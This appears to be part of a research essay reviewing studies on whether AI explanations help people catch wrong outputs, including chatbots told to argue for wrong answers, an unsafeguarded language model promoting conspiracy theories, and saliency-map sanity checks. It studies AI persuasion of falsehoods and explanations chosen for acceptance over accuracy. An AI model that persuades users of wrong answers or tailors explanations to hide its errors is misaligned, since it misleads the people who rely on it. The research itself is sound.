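*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested how far people learn this. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, and then discussed five of them with a chatbot instructed to argue for a particular answer. For the first four questions, a helpful chatbot always argued for the right answer and an unhelpful one always argued for the wrong answer. In the third experiment, the fifth question was the one the participant had got right with the most confidence (95% on average), and both chatbots argued for the wrong answer.

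| Participants persuaded of the wrong answer | Helpful until then | Unhelpful until then |
|---|---|---|
| Saw the right answer after each conversation | 67% | 21% |
| Never saw the right answers | 38% | 48% |

The difference in the bottom row is small enough to be chance. Without feedback, people relied about equally on a chatbot that had been right four times and one that had been wrong four times. With feedback, they learned to resist the unhelpful chatbot, so the objection is correct when people get feedback. But two thirds of those who had learned that the helpful chatbot was reliable then gave up a right answer because of the chatbot. They had learned from feedback how much to trust it in general, which doesn't help much with telling its wrong answers from its right ones. If a model is right 80% of the time, most feedback on its answers will encourage people to accept them.

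Learning was also weaker when people knew less. In the first experiment, the fifth question was one the participant had been unsure about. The unhelpful chatbot persuaded 61% of participants on it, even though they had just seen the chatbot get four questions wrong. They rated its reliability at an average of 2.5 out of 7, so many people followed advice from a source they considered unreliable. The participants were undergraduates with no money at stake, and people might be more careful with decisions that matter to them. But Jones and colleagues point out that people mostly consult chatbots about things they don't already know, and that feedback on dietary, financial or career advice may come late or not at all.

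### Simplifying without hiding

No one can follow billions of calculations, so every usable explanation leaves things out, and someone has to choose what to leave out with the reader in mind. If every such choice counted as seeking acceptance, the argument would rule out explaining anything. In *Feasibility of Folk Science*, Keil (2010) notes that laypeople have a coarse understanding and overestimate it, but that scientists also depend on simplifying and on deferring to one another, and science still succeeds. Leaving things out can even help people find errors. In the apartment experiments, participants who saw the model's numbers corrected an absurd price less than those who saw only the price.

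The reply is that choosing an explanation because people can follow it differs from choosing it because they agree with it. Suppose a bank's model is a decision tree with 40 levels, the explanation has room for ten, and one of the model's rules turns down applicants whose postcode ends in 7. If the designers keep the rules that affect the most applicants, they will drop this one only if it affects few people. If they instead try several versions and keep the one that users find most reasonable, they will probably drop the rule however many people it affects, because it looks absurd. Both explanations have ten levels and are equally easy to read, but the second probably omits the postcode rule, which an auditor would want to see.

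Herman proposed that researchers first build the most accurate explanation that the chosen format allows, without considering users, and only then simplify it or adapt it to them. Comparing the two versions would show what the second had lost, even if people still preferred it. The comparison would have to go beyond average accuracy, because dropping a rule that affects one applicant in a thousand hardly changes the average.

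### Whether candour pays

One objection to premise 3 is that people may value candour. If a model's explanations make its weak answers easy to recognise, users may rely more on its other answers. In the formula, a would rise as b fell. A model that is right 80% of the time gives four right outputs for every wrong one, so a one-point rise in a offsets a four-point fall in b. An explanation could lower b by 50 points without reducing overall acceptance if it also raised a by 12.5 points.

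This is possible, so candour can increase acceptance when people start out too sceptical of right answers. But even if people accepted all 80 right outputs with Explanation B, it would get only 86 acceptances, still fewer than A's 92. Whoever chooses the explanations would then have reason to prefer the candid one only if they considered more than acceptance, such as the cost of mistakes or whether customers are still using the product a year later.

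Jones and colleagues' results suggest that current chatbots have little room to gain trust through candour. In the first conversation of their fourth experiment, before OpenAI's GPT-5 had any track record, it persuaded 83% of the participants who disagreed with it. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in such systems starts high and is "lost rather than gained".

In their transcripts, chatbots were sometimes candid enough to give up the answer they had been arguing for, almost always when that answer was wrong. When a chatbot did this, only 8% of the participants who had disagreed with it adopted its assigned answer, compared with 71% otherwise. Premise 3 predicts this drop, which is also what we would want. Some of the difference may come from participants who argued well enough to make the chatbot give in. Chatbots that flattered the participant in their first message were more likely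 to succeed, but the researchers did not assign flattery at random, so they can't say that it caused this.

### Whether truth is easier to defend

The most hopeful objection is that a wrong answer is harder to explain convincingly than a right one. Someone defending a false claim has less good evidence and is more likely to slip into contradiction. If so, even an explanation designed to persuade would be less convincing when the output was wrong, and its persuasiveness would always be some evidence of correctness.

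Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested this with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then discussed it with a language model that argued either for or against it. Another AI system fact-checked the theories and rated about nine in ten false. The first experiment used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o without its usual safeguards. Arguing for the theory raised belief by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale, and arguing against it lowered belief by 12.1 points. The difference in size between these effects could easily be chance. Participants who heard the case for the theory rated the arguments as stronger than those who heard the case against it (4.11 out of 5, compared with 3.84), although 26.5% of the factual claims checked in the case for were false, compared with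 11.8% in the case against.

Truth did have some advantages. Arguments against a theory moved 16% of participants by 40 points or more, while arguments for one moved only 7% that far. Participants were also much more willing to write and share posts agreeing with the case they had heard when that case was against the theory. And when Costello and colleagues told the ordinary GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, its case for the theories raised belief by only 4.6 points, while its case against them still lowered belief by 11. One reason was that the model didn't promote the theory in about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to, and often argued against it instead.

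Accurate claims moved some people towards false conclusions. The model could emphasise suggestive facts and leave out their context. Written reasoning can mislead in the same way when it lists plausible steps but omits the hint that led the model to its answer. Checking each sentence for accuracy would not reveal either omission.

Jones and colleagues found that chatbots were more persuasive when arguing for the right answer, mainly when people were already confident in their own answers. They pooled 677 conversations in which the participant disagreed with the chatbot and the chatbot's track record couldn't confound the comparison. Chatbots persuaded 81% of participants when arguing for the right answer and 71% when arguing for the wrong one. The estimated gap was only about 1 percentage point at 50% initial confidence, but about 17 points at 90%. Most of this increase arose because people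 who were right were much harder to mislead when they were confident. This fits the results of Costello and colleagues, whose participants were unsure by design.

In the third experiment, some participants saw only the chatbot's answer, without its reasons. Over the first four questions, among participants who received no feedback and disagreed with the chatbot, the answer alone persuaded 25% when it was right and 32% when it was wrong. A conversation persuaded 81% when the chatbot was right and 48% when it was wrong. Hearing the chatbot's reasons therefore made people more likely to accept wrong answers, but it raised their acceptance of right answers far more. This is the best evidence here against the argument that seeking acceptance hides errors, because the chatbot was trying to persuade people whether it was right or wrong, and they still became better at telling right answers from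 wrong ones. However, the evidence comes from an exploratory analysis of questions on which participants had been 87% confident on average, and participants could question the chatbot, which they couldn't do with a fixed explanation.

The advantage may also come from the model believing the answer rather than from the answer being true. A chatbot arguing for the right answer is usually arguing for the answer it would have given anyway, so these experiments can't separate the two causes. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports the pattern in its title. If belief is the cause, the advantage would offer little protection against a model's sincere mistakes, which are the errors that people most often need an explanation to expose.

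The argument can also hold when explanations are modestly more persuasive for right answers than for wrong ones. In the fourth experiment, GPT-5 persuaded 78% of participants when it was right and 63% when it was wrong, a 15-point difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Explanation A has the same 15-point difference, at 95% and 80%, yet users still accept 16 of the 20 errors. Anyone selecting for acceptance could gain more of it by raising the rate for wrong answers, even if the rate for right answers always stayed higher.

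## User studies: do explanations make people accept wrong answers?

If people judge explanations by how well they fit expectations (premise 1), then a sensible-looking explanation should make them more willing to accept an output, whether or not it is right. Researchers can test this by showing people the same outputs with and without explanations and counting how many right and wrong ones they accept in each case.

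### The same advice with and without reasons

By 2020, several studies had found that people made better decisions when an AI system explained its recommendations. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, pointed out that in these studies the AI alone did better than people with its help. In one study, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews got 51.1% right alone and 74.6% with the AI's help, while the AI alone got 87.0%. They would have scored higher just by agreeing with the AI more often, so their improvement did not show that explanations had helped them judge its answers.

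Bansal and colleagues designed a test that people could not do well on just by copying an AI. People recruited online judged whether 50 reviews of beers or books were positive or negative, or answered 20 questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. The researchers picked items on which the AI was about as accurate as people, so it got 84% of the reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions right. People judging reviews earned an extra bonus only if they got more than 90% right, which they couldn't do by accepting all of the AI's answers.

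About 100 people took part in each condition. One group saw the AI's answer and its confidence as a percentage. Others also saw an explanation. For reviews, LIME highlighted the words that mattered most to the answer. For LSAT questions, a researcher wrote up to two sentences arguing for the AI's answer, in the same tone whether that answer was right or wrong.

Explanations made no reliable difference to overall accuracy. On beer reviews, people got 89% right without them and 88% with them. But on both the beer reviews and the LSAT questions, people who saw an explanation for the AI's answer did better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong, and these effects offset each other in the average. The reviews had only two possible answers, so this means people accepted the AI's answer more often both when it was right and when it was wrong (a and b both rose).

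Participants' own accounts suggest that skimming is one reason. Among those who had seen explanations, about 9% said they used them to read faster, and only about 5% to check the AI's reasoning. Suppose a review opens with praise and ends with a complaint, and the AI wrongly calls it positive. LIME highlights the praise, and a reader who is skimming may never reach the complaint. The praise may well be what misled the model, so the highlighting can be faithful and still lead the reader to repeat the model's mistake.

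The book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about one, people who saw explanations did about 5% better than those who saw only the confidence score. Bansal and colleagues think this happened because most people could easily see the AI's mistakes. Participants learned the right answer after every item, and one wrote that they stopped taking the AI's advice after it led to two wrong answers. That fits what Jones and colleagues found about feedback, but feedback doesn't explain why people did better with explanations than with the confidence score alone.

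### A newer model and 240 car buyers

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) reported a similar experiment with a much more capable model. In it, 240 people who had bought or evaluated used cars judged whether asking prices were reasonable or too high. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 advised them based on each car's photographs and technical details. The researchers chose the cars so that the advice was right for 75% of them.

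Half the participants also read the model's written explanation. Half of those who read it, and half of those who didn't, saw what the model had concluded from the photographs alone and from the technical details alone. This made four groups of 60 people.

| What participants saw | Right advice accepted (a) | Wrong advice accepted (b) | a − b | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 67.8% | 56.2% | 11.6 | 61.8% |
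| Advice and separate conclusions | 72.1% | 63.6% | 8.5 | 63.1% |
| Advice and explanation | 71.9% | 60.0% | 11.9 | 63.9% |
| Advice, separate conclusions and explanations | 77.4% | 64.6% | 12.8 | 66.9% |

Averaged over both displays, explanations raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. People corrected wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them. The first change is statistically reliable, but the second could easily be due to chance.

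Mishra and colleagues found no reliable difference between the effect of explanations on acceptance of right advice and their effect on acceptance of wrong advice (p = 0.39). They therefore warn against concluding that explanations increase acceptance only when the advice is right. Three quarters of the decisions involved right advice, so the experiment could detect a change there more easily. For wrong advice, the results are compatible with explanations lowering the correction rate from 40% to about 32%, or raising it to about 44%.

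Explanations increased the number of correct decisions, as the researchers had predicted before collecting data. But even the most accurate group got only 66.9% right, and its members could have reached 75% by accepting all of the model's advice.

When the model reached the same conclusion from the photographs and from the technical details, showing participants both conclusions raised their acceptance of right advice from 70.8% to 80.0%, but cut their correction of wrong advice from 37.5% to 25.0%. When the conclusions conflicted, showing the conflict changed almost nothing. The researchers had arranged for the advice to be right 75% of the time whether or not the conclusions agreed. Participants received no feedback, so they couldn't find out that agreement didn't make the advice more likely to be right. Both conclusions also came from the same model, which could make the same mistake twice,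 so their agreement gave less reason for trust than agreement between two sources usually does.

Mishra and colleagues cite an earlier meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of many studies, which found that AI help improved people's performance but adding explanations didn't improve it further on average. Berger and colleagues' data on ten tasks also showed no clear pattern of explanations helping people tell right answers from wrong ones. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that much of the extra reliance on explained predictions was on wrong ones.

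### Judging a prediction by its explanation alone

Participants in these experiments had other evidence besides the explanation, because they could read the review or look at the car. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) removed most of this evidence. It showed people a photograph and an explanation of a classifier's prediction, hid the name of the predicted category, and asked whether the prediction was right. For most people, the explanation was the only useful clue.

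The researchers tested four methods, with 50 people in each study. GradCAM produces a saliency map for an already trained model. BagNet classifies a picture by adding up evidence from small regions, and its map shows how much each region contributed. ProtoPNet and ProtoTree classify a picture by comparing parts of it with parts of training pictures, and they show the matches.

| Pictures and method | Right predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed | Difference |
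|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, GradCAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 5.2 |
| Birds, BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 18.0 |
| Birds, ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 19.6 |
| Birds, ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 3.2 |
| Varied objects, GradCAM | 70.8% | 55.2% | 15.6 |
| Varied objects, BagNet | 66.0% | 64.4% | 1.6 |

In every study, people believed more than half of the wrong predictions. Kim and colleagues call this confirmation bias, but the data can't show that the explanations caused it, because there was no comparison group without explanations. Such a group would have had nothing to judge. People may assume that a prediction is right until something makes them doubt it. The last column is more informative because it shows how well people could use the explanations to tell right predictions from wrong ones. The best method achieved a difference of about 20 points out of a possible 100.

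Kim and colleagues also gave people a harder task, in which accepting every explanation was less useful. Participants saw explanations for four possible answers and had to choose the correct one, so guessing would get 25% right. With GradCAM and bird pictures, they chose correctly 71.2% of the time when the classifier was right, but only 26.4% of the time when it was wrong. When it was wrong, they chose the classifier's answer 53.6% of the time. The GradCAM maps often showed people the classifier's answer, but gave them almost no help in finding the correct one when the classifier was wrong.

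Participants still valued explanations highly, and said they would give up more accuracy to keep them in high-risk uses than in low-risk ones. For a low-risk use such as identifying birds, they would switch to a model without explanations only if it were 6.2% more accurate on average. For a high-risk use such as driving, they wanted 10.9%.

### Whether any reason will do

People may accept more answers because the explanations fit what they expect, or simply because there are explanations. In a social psychology experiment, a researcher asked to go ahead of people at a library photocopier. When the request was for a few copies, 60% agreed if the researcher gave no reason, and 94% agreed if the researcher claimed to be in a rush. Almost as many, 93%, agreed when the researcher gave the uninformative reason "because I have to make copies".

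In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) tried the same idea with a mock-up of a diet app. Thirty people used it to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. The app recommended salad for lunch. One group saw no explanations, another saw real ones, and a third saw empty ones, such as a statement that the app needed her details "because they are necessary for the algorithm".

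Four of the ten people given empty explanations chose the salad, as did four of the ten given real ones, but none of the ten given no explanations did. On a five-point scale of trust in the algorithm and its recommendations, the median was 3 without explanations, 4 with empty ones and 5 with real ones. With only ten people per group, these differences may be due to chance. The empty explanations also promised users the best result if they followed the recommendation, since the algorithm had calculated it. This promise contained no information about how the algorithm works, but some participants mentioned it when they explained their choice.

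Premise 1 would be wrong if empty explanations generally worked as well as real ones, because people wouldn't be checking the content against their expectations. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) varied whether an image classifier's explanations made sense to people. Participants who saw explanations that made less sense underestimated the classifier's accuracy, whatever accuracy they had observed while using it. This is the most direct support for premise 1 among these experiments. It also means that a good model can lose people's trust because its reasons look odd.

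*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which full explanations of a software agent's choices lowered trust compared with no explanation, although the agent was trustworthy. The researchers suspect the explanations were too long or complex.

*My, my, how can I resist you?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2023) found a more puzzling exception. Eighty people guessed whether old Eurovision songs had come first or last, then saw an AI's predictions and could change their answers. The predictions were fake and right only half the time. Half the participants also read explanations that ChatGPT had written around a randomly chosen line of the lyrics. Fewer of these participants followed the AI's suggestions, yet they reported trusting it more.

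Before anyone saw a prediction, the people who later got explanations had spent longer on their first guesses and got 70% right, compared with 63% in the other group, so they may have been more careful or confident from the start. Only 31 people completed the trust questionnaire. The study is weak evidence that made-up explanations reduce acceptance, but it illustrates how reported trust and actual reliance can move in opposite directions.

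Another result counts against a simple version of premise 1. Kim and colleagues measured how well each GradCAM map picked out the object in the picture and found almost no relation with people's confidence in the prediction. We would expect a map on the bird to look more sensible than one on a branch, so either participants didn't judge the maps this way or the measure didn't capture what they were looking at. An explanation's content affects people's judgements, but it's less clear which features persuade them.

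### Preferring one explanation and doing better with another

Developers can choose explanations by asking users which they like only if users tend to like the ones that help them most. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested whether they do in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*. Participants looked at photographs of meals and decided whether fat made up at least a certain share of the nutrients. A simulated AI gave advice that was right 75% of the time, with two kinds of explanation. One listed the main ingredients the AI had recognised, and the other showed four photographs of plates it considered similar.

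People trusted and preferred the ingredient lists but recognised the AI's mistakes better with the photographs. In one case, the AI had mistaken churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, and anyone who compared the churros with the four photographs could see the error. A company that chose between the two by user ratings would have picked the ingredient lists, which exposed fewer errors, as premise 4 predicts.

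Buçinca and colleagues also ran a version in which people only had to predict what the AI would say, a task researchers often use because it is easy to score. Participants preferred and trusted the photographs instead. The team thinks that predicting the AI's answer forces people to study its explanations, whereas people making a real decision can ignore them. So the method that does best in a laboratory test of understanding can do worse than others once people have other things to think about.

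People's ratings of explanations may not even show which ones help them predict a model's outputs. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, had 32 students with some training in computer science or statistics predict a model's outputs before and after seeing explanations. The models classified film reviews or predicted from personal data whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The researchers included equal numbers of right and wrong outputs so that students couldn't succeed by working out the true answer and assuming the model's output matched it.

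Only two of the five explanation methods reliably improved students' predictions in any of the twenty comparisons reported. LIME improved them by about 11 percentage points on the income data. A method that compared each case with a typical example improved them by about 10 points when students had to say how a small change to a case would affect the output. Chance alone would produce about one such gain in twenty comparisons. Students' ratings of the explanations didn't appear to predict how much they helped with the altered cases. Some of the highest ratings went to a combination of several methods, which produced no reliable improvement.

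Bansal and colleagues saw the same gap with beer reviews. When a researcher picked the highlighted phrases, 53% of participants found the explanations useful, compared with 38% when LIME picked them, but accuracy didn't reliably improve. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) therefore recommends measuring error recovery as well as confidence and trust.

### Dermatologists and melanoma

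Professionals might use explanations better than volunteers do. Two studies tested this with a system that distinguished melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles. It named and outlined features dermatologists look for, such as grey patterns or black dots at the edge. Dermatologists had annotated the training pictures, so the explanations used terms doctors already use.

In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) had 116 clinicians diagnose pictures of melanomas and moles in three rounds, first alone, then with an AI's diagnosis, then with its diagnosis and explanation. Balanced accuracy, which gives melanomas and moles equal weight, rose from 66.2% to 72.3% with the AI's diagnosis. It was 73.2% with explanations, but that second increase could easily be due to chance.

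Explanations raised clinicians' trust in the AI's decisions by an average of 17.5% and their confidence in their own diagnoses by 12.3%. Clinicians agreed with 63.0% of the AI's wrong diagnoses before they saw explanations and 67.9% afterwards. This increase might be chance too, since the data are compatible with a change between a fall of about 1 point and a rise of about 11. The study therefore shows more trust without a clear gain in accuracy, but it doesn't settle whether explanations led clinicians to accept more errors.

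The 2024 study also offers a small test of premise 1 among experts. In the first round, clinicians chose reasons for each diagnosis, which the researchers later compared with the AI's reasons. When clinicians agreed with the AI's diagnosis, they trusted the AI slightly more if its reasons overlapped with their own. The correlation was only 0.087, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, so the overlap explains very little of their trust.

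The second study had a better result. Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, tested an improved version of the system with 76 dermatologists while tracking their eye movements. Balanced accuracy rose from 79.9% with the AI's diagnosis alone to 82.7% when explanations were added. Each dermatologist saw 16 pictures, so the gain was roughly one extra correct diagnosis for every two dermatologists. With explanations, 34 dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

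The researchers suggest several reasons for the difference from the earlier study. The classifier was more accurate, the dermatologists had to make a diagnosis but not rate their trust and confidence, and the system displayed only the explanation it was most confident about, whereas the earlier version displayed all its explanations, including doubtful ones. If this last change helped, designers could benefit from showing less, because the shorter explanation was both easier to read and more likely to be right.

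However, the round with explanations always came second and used the same pictures, so dermatologists may have improved because they were seeing the pictures for the second time. The researchers argue that doctors rarely remember individual medical images, but the evidence they cite comes from radiology, and a second look might help even a doctor who doesn't remember the first.

Greater agreement with the AI could also account for part of the gain. In the 753 diagnoses covered by the eye-tracking analysis, dermatologists agreed with the AI 85.5% of the time without explanations and 87.4% with them. An increase of about 2 points in agreement can raise accuracy by at most about 2 points, so it wouldn't explain the whole 2.8-point gain if the same rates held for all the diagnoses. Some of the gain may therefore come from dermatologists catching more of the AI's wrong diagnoses. A study that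 gave half the dermatologists explanations in the first round could separate this effect from the benefit of a second look.

### Amateurs, low stakes and chosen errors

Most of these experiments used online volunteers, who may be less careful with a task that pays a few dollars than with a real decision. But Bansal and colleagues paid participants for accuracy and still found that explanations raised acceptance of wrong answers on two of their three tasks. Buçinca and colleagues also cite research showing that people use mental shortcuts even in medical diagnosis, where the stakes are high.

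Expertise matters partly because experts already accept most right answers, so if an explanation makes them accept more answers, most of the additional ones may be wrong. Suppose an explanation makes people accept one in ten of the AI answers they would otherwise have rejected, whether right or wrong. Among the car buyers who saw only advice, acceptance of right answers (a) would rise by about 3 points and acceptance of wrong answers (b) by about 4. If the advice is right 75% of the time, they would make about 1.3 more correct decisions per hundred. For a specialist who already accepts 95% of right answers and only 20% of wrong ones, a would rise by half a point and b by 8 points, and the specialist would make about 1.6 fewer correct decisions per hundred.

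Experts may be harder to sway, or better at checking explanations. In the 2024 dermatology study, clinicians with more experience of examining skin under magnification gained slightly more from explanations than those with less. In the 2025 study, years of experience made no clear difference. Neither result is evidence that experts do worse with explanations, but both studies were too small to rule out a modest effect.

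The artificial error rates are a more serious limitation. To get enough errors to study, researchers choose cases on which the AI fails 16% to 50% of the time. Users of a product that fails once in a hundred cases might become much more complacent, since they would see a long run of right answers before each mistake. The product's errors might also be harder to notice than those in a beer review. We therefore can't infer from these experiments how often users of a very reliable system accept its mistakes.

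Even the large studies tested few distinct errors. Bansal and colleagues had hundreds of people judge beer reviews, but the AI was wrong about only 8 of the 50 reviews, and everyone saw the same 8. Mishra and colleagues used 16 cars for which the advice was wrong. Recruiting more people makes the estimates for those mistakes more precise, but it doesn't show whether other mistakes would be equally easy to miss. This matters because, with the book reviews, the effect of explanations on wrong answers reversed when the AI's mistakes were ones most people could see for themselves.

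## Saliency maps that look right whatever the model has learned

People in the user studies had no way to check whether an explanation matched the model, but researchers can check a saliency map by keeping the photograph the same, changing the model, and seeing whether the map changes. If the map stays the same, its appearance must come from something other than the model's reasons, the possibility described in premise 2.

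### From a class score to a picture

The gradient saliency maps of Simonyan and colleagues use the derivative of one class score with respect to every pixel. Backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes all of these derivatives at once.

An image classifier consists of layers of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by learned weights and adds the results, and in most networks a rule called ReLU turns negative totals into zero. The program runs the photograph forward through the layers and notes which units had positive totals. Then it works backwards from the score for, say, "cat", multiplying by the weights. It stops the signal at any unit that ReLU set to zero, because a small change there would not have reached the score. The number that arrives at a pixel is that pixel's derivative.

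Maps made this way tend to be noisy. In *Striving for Simplicity*, Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) proposed a cleaner version called guided backpropagation, which also stops the signal in the backward pass wherever that signal is negative. A negative signal belongs to a unit that lowers the class score, so the method discards the evidence against the class.

A made-up network with two pixels and two units shows what this can do:

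A = max(0, x₁ + x₂), B = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

cat = 4A − B, dog = 2A − 3B

If x₁ is 3 and x₂ is 1, both units are active and the network answers "cat", by 14 to 2. The two methods give the pixels these values:

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient for "cat" | 3 | 5 |
| Gradient for "dog" | −1 | 5 |
| Guided backpropagation for "cat" | 4 | 4 |
| Guided backpropagation for "dog" | 2 | 2 |

The gradient differs between the classes. Guided backpropagation ignores unit B, which lowers the score of both classes, and gives the two pixels equal values for each class. Software usually rescales a map before displaying it, so a viewer would see the same picture for "cat" and "dog".

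Springenberg and colleagues acknowledged that their method, guided backpropagation, does not compute a true gradient. They wanted to see what the higher layers of a network had learned, and they recommended the method because it "produces sharper visualizations". People chose it for its looks, although nobody trained it to persuade anyone. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) write in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that visual appeal often guided the development of other saliency methods too.

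### Scrambling the model

Four years before the study with the arthritis example, Adebayo and colleagues proposed two tests of whether a map depends on what the model has learned. One replaces the network's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, until no learned weights remain. The other trains a new network on the same pictures with shuffled labels. Such a network can memorise its training labels (theirs got more than 95% of them right) but can only guess on new pictures. In both tests, a map that reflects what the original network learned should change a great deal.

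They ran the tests on networks for photographs, handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. Besides the two methods above, they tested Grad-CAM, which uses gradients at one of the network's last layers and gives a coarser map, and Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies that map by the one from guided backpropagation. They also tested integrated gradients, which adds up the gradients as a blank image is gradually changed into the input image, then multiplies the sum by the pixel values.

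| Method | What happened to the map when the weights became random |
|---|---|
| Gradient | Changed |
| Grad-CAM | Changed |
| Guided backpropagation | Hardly changed |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Hardly changed |
| Integrated gradients | Signs changed, but the object stayed visible |

By one measure, which takes account of whether each pixel counts for or against the class, integrated gradients' maps stopped resembling the originals almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. But in the map for a photograph of a junco, a small bird, a viewer could still make out the bird after several more blocks of layers had been randomized. Integrated gradients multiplies by the pixel values, which helps explain this, since even random numbers multiplied by a picture of a bird will look somewhat like a bird. Grad-CAM passed the test, but on one of the similarity measures its maps stayed about as close to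 the originals as guided backpropagation's did.

When the network was trained on shuffled labels, guided backpropagation's maps changed visibly but still marked most of a handwritten 0 as evidence for the answer. Someone who saw only one of these maps would have no reason to suspect that the network had learned nothing useful about digits.

Adebayo and colleagues also compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, a standard image-processing tool that marks sharp changes in brightness. An edge detector uses no classifier or training data, so its output can't show why a classifier labeled a photograph "junco". Yet the output looked strikingly like the maps from guided backpropagation. In a photograph of a single object, such as a bird, most of the sharp edges may well belong to that object, so a viewer who expects the classifier to rely on the bird will see an outlined bird and feel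 reassured.

### How guided backpropagation redraws the photograph

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, worked out why the picture still appears in the map whatever the model has learned. Their analysis starts with a network whose weights are all random. The first layer applies a few hundred small filters to every patch of the photograph. A filter is a list of weights, w, and it responds to a patch y when w·y is positive. A single random filter looks like noise, but the average of those that respond to a patch looks like the patch, because filters that point away from it don't respond.

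The backward pass adds up the responding filters, each multiplied by the signal that reaches it from above, so what it draws at each patch is roughly

(average signal) × (average responding filter).

In a network with random filters, the signals in ordinary backpropagation are positive about as often as they are negative. Their average is close to zero, so the filters cancel out and the map is noise, as it should be for a network that has learned nothing. Guided backpropagation deletes the negative signals, which makes the average positive. The filters then add up to each patch of the photograph, and the patches together reproduce the photograph. In an experiment with 256 random filters, guided backpropagation produced a recognisable tabby cat, while ordinary backpropagation produced noise.

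Training changes this less than one might hope. Trained filters in the first layer respond mainly to edges, so flat areas disappear and the map becomes a cleaner, partial copy of the photograph. When Nie and colleagues kept the trained filters of the VGG-16 network but gave random weights to the last layers, which turn the detected features into class scores, guided backpropagation's map stayed almost the same. They also computed maps for two randomly chosen classes on each of 10,000 photographs, and the guided backpropagation maps for the two classes differed far less than the gradient maps.

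One of their examples involves a wrong output. They altered a photograph of a panda so slightly that it still looked like a panda, but VGG-16 now called it a busby, which is a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed considerably. Guided backpropagation gave nearly the same clean picture for the wrong answer as for the right one, so it could not have helped anyone to choose between them. (People can also manipulate maps on purpose, since *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) notes that changes to an image too small to see can alter them.)

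### What the critics of the tests found

A map could also be the same for a trained network and a random one because it is right about both. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing except the digit. A trained network should use the digit, and a random network may respond to it too, so we should expect similar maps even from a good method.

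They therefore designed tasks in which the right map would look different. In one, each picture combined two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the label depended only on the photograph from one particular group, in this case the espresso. Guided backpropagation marked both halves for an untrained network, but only the espresso for the trained one. In another task, they added a shape to a digit and trained one network to name the shape and another to name the digit. Guided backpropagation marked the correct object for each network.

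So guided backpropagation is not entirely independent of the model. The results fit the analysis by Nie and colleagues, in which training determines which patches the filters let through. A network whose task never involves baboons can learn to filter them out, leaving them out of the reconstruction. But the tasks were specially built, and the evidence is mostly example maps. On ordinary photographs of one object, the method still produces a reassuring picture for a network that has learned nothing.

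Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) raised a different problem in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. Pure noise gets an excellent score, because two random maps have nothing in common and a method that draws random dots would therefore seem highly sensitive to the model. Gradient maps are noisy, which may account for part of their success. Binder and colleagues also showed that randomising the top layers leaves more of the network intact than it seems to. Units that were strongly active lower down usually still have a large influence on the output. In some networks, connections also bypass the randomised layer and class scores can stay much the same, in which case an accurate map should too.

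They then ran another kind of test on 1,000 photographs, blurring the regions that each map ranked highest and measuring how far the class score fell. Guided backpropagation clearly beat the gradient and integrated gradients, the reverse of the ranking from the randomisation test. This result counts seriously against discarding the method outright. However, blurring changes detailed regions much more than empty sky, so a map of edges could do fairly well on this test without any information about the classifier.

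Both groups of critics accept that an explanation should depend on the model. Binder and colleagues conclude that the test can show whether randomising the model affects a map at all, but can't rank the methods that pass. Researchers still use it in roughly this way. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, lists it among the tests of fidelity, and *Playing the network backward* (2026) runs it without the similarity measure that Binder and colleagues criticised. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls such checks necessary but not sufficient. For example, Grad-CAM passed the test, but its maps for bird pictures barely helped people in the study by Kim and colleagues to tell right predictions from wrong ones.

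### Watermarks on cats and dogs

Random networks are a crude comparison, because no hospital would use one. An engineer needs maps that differ between a sound model and one that relies on a shortcut, when both work well on the test data. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, made this comparison with 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs. For some networks, they placed a translucent watermark over part of the image in 80% of the dog photographs but only 20% of the cat photographs. For others, they put it on half of each, so that it did not help distinguish cats from dogs. They trained the remaining networks on photographs without the watermark.

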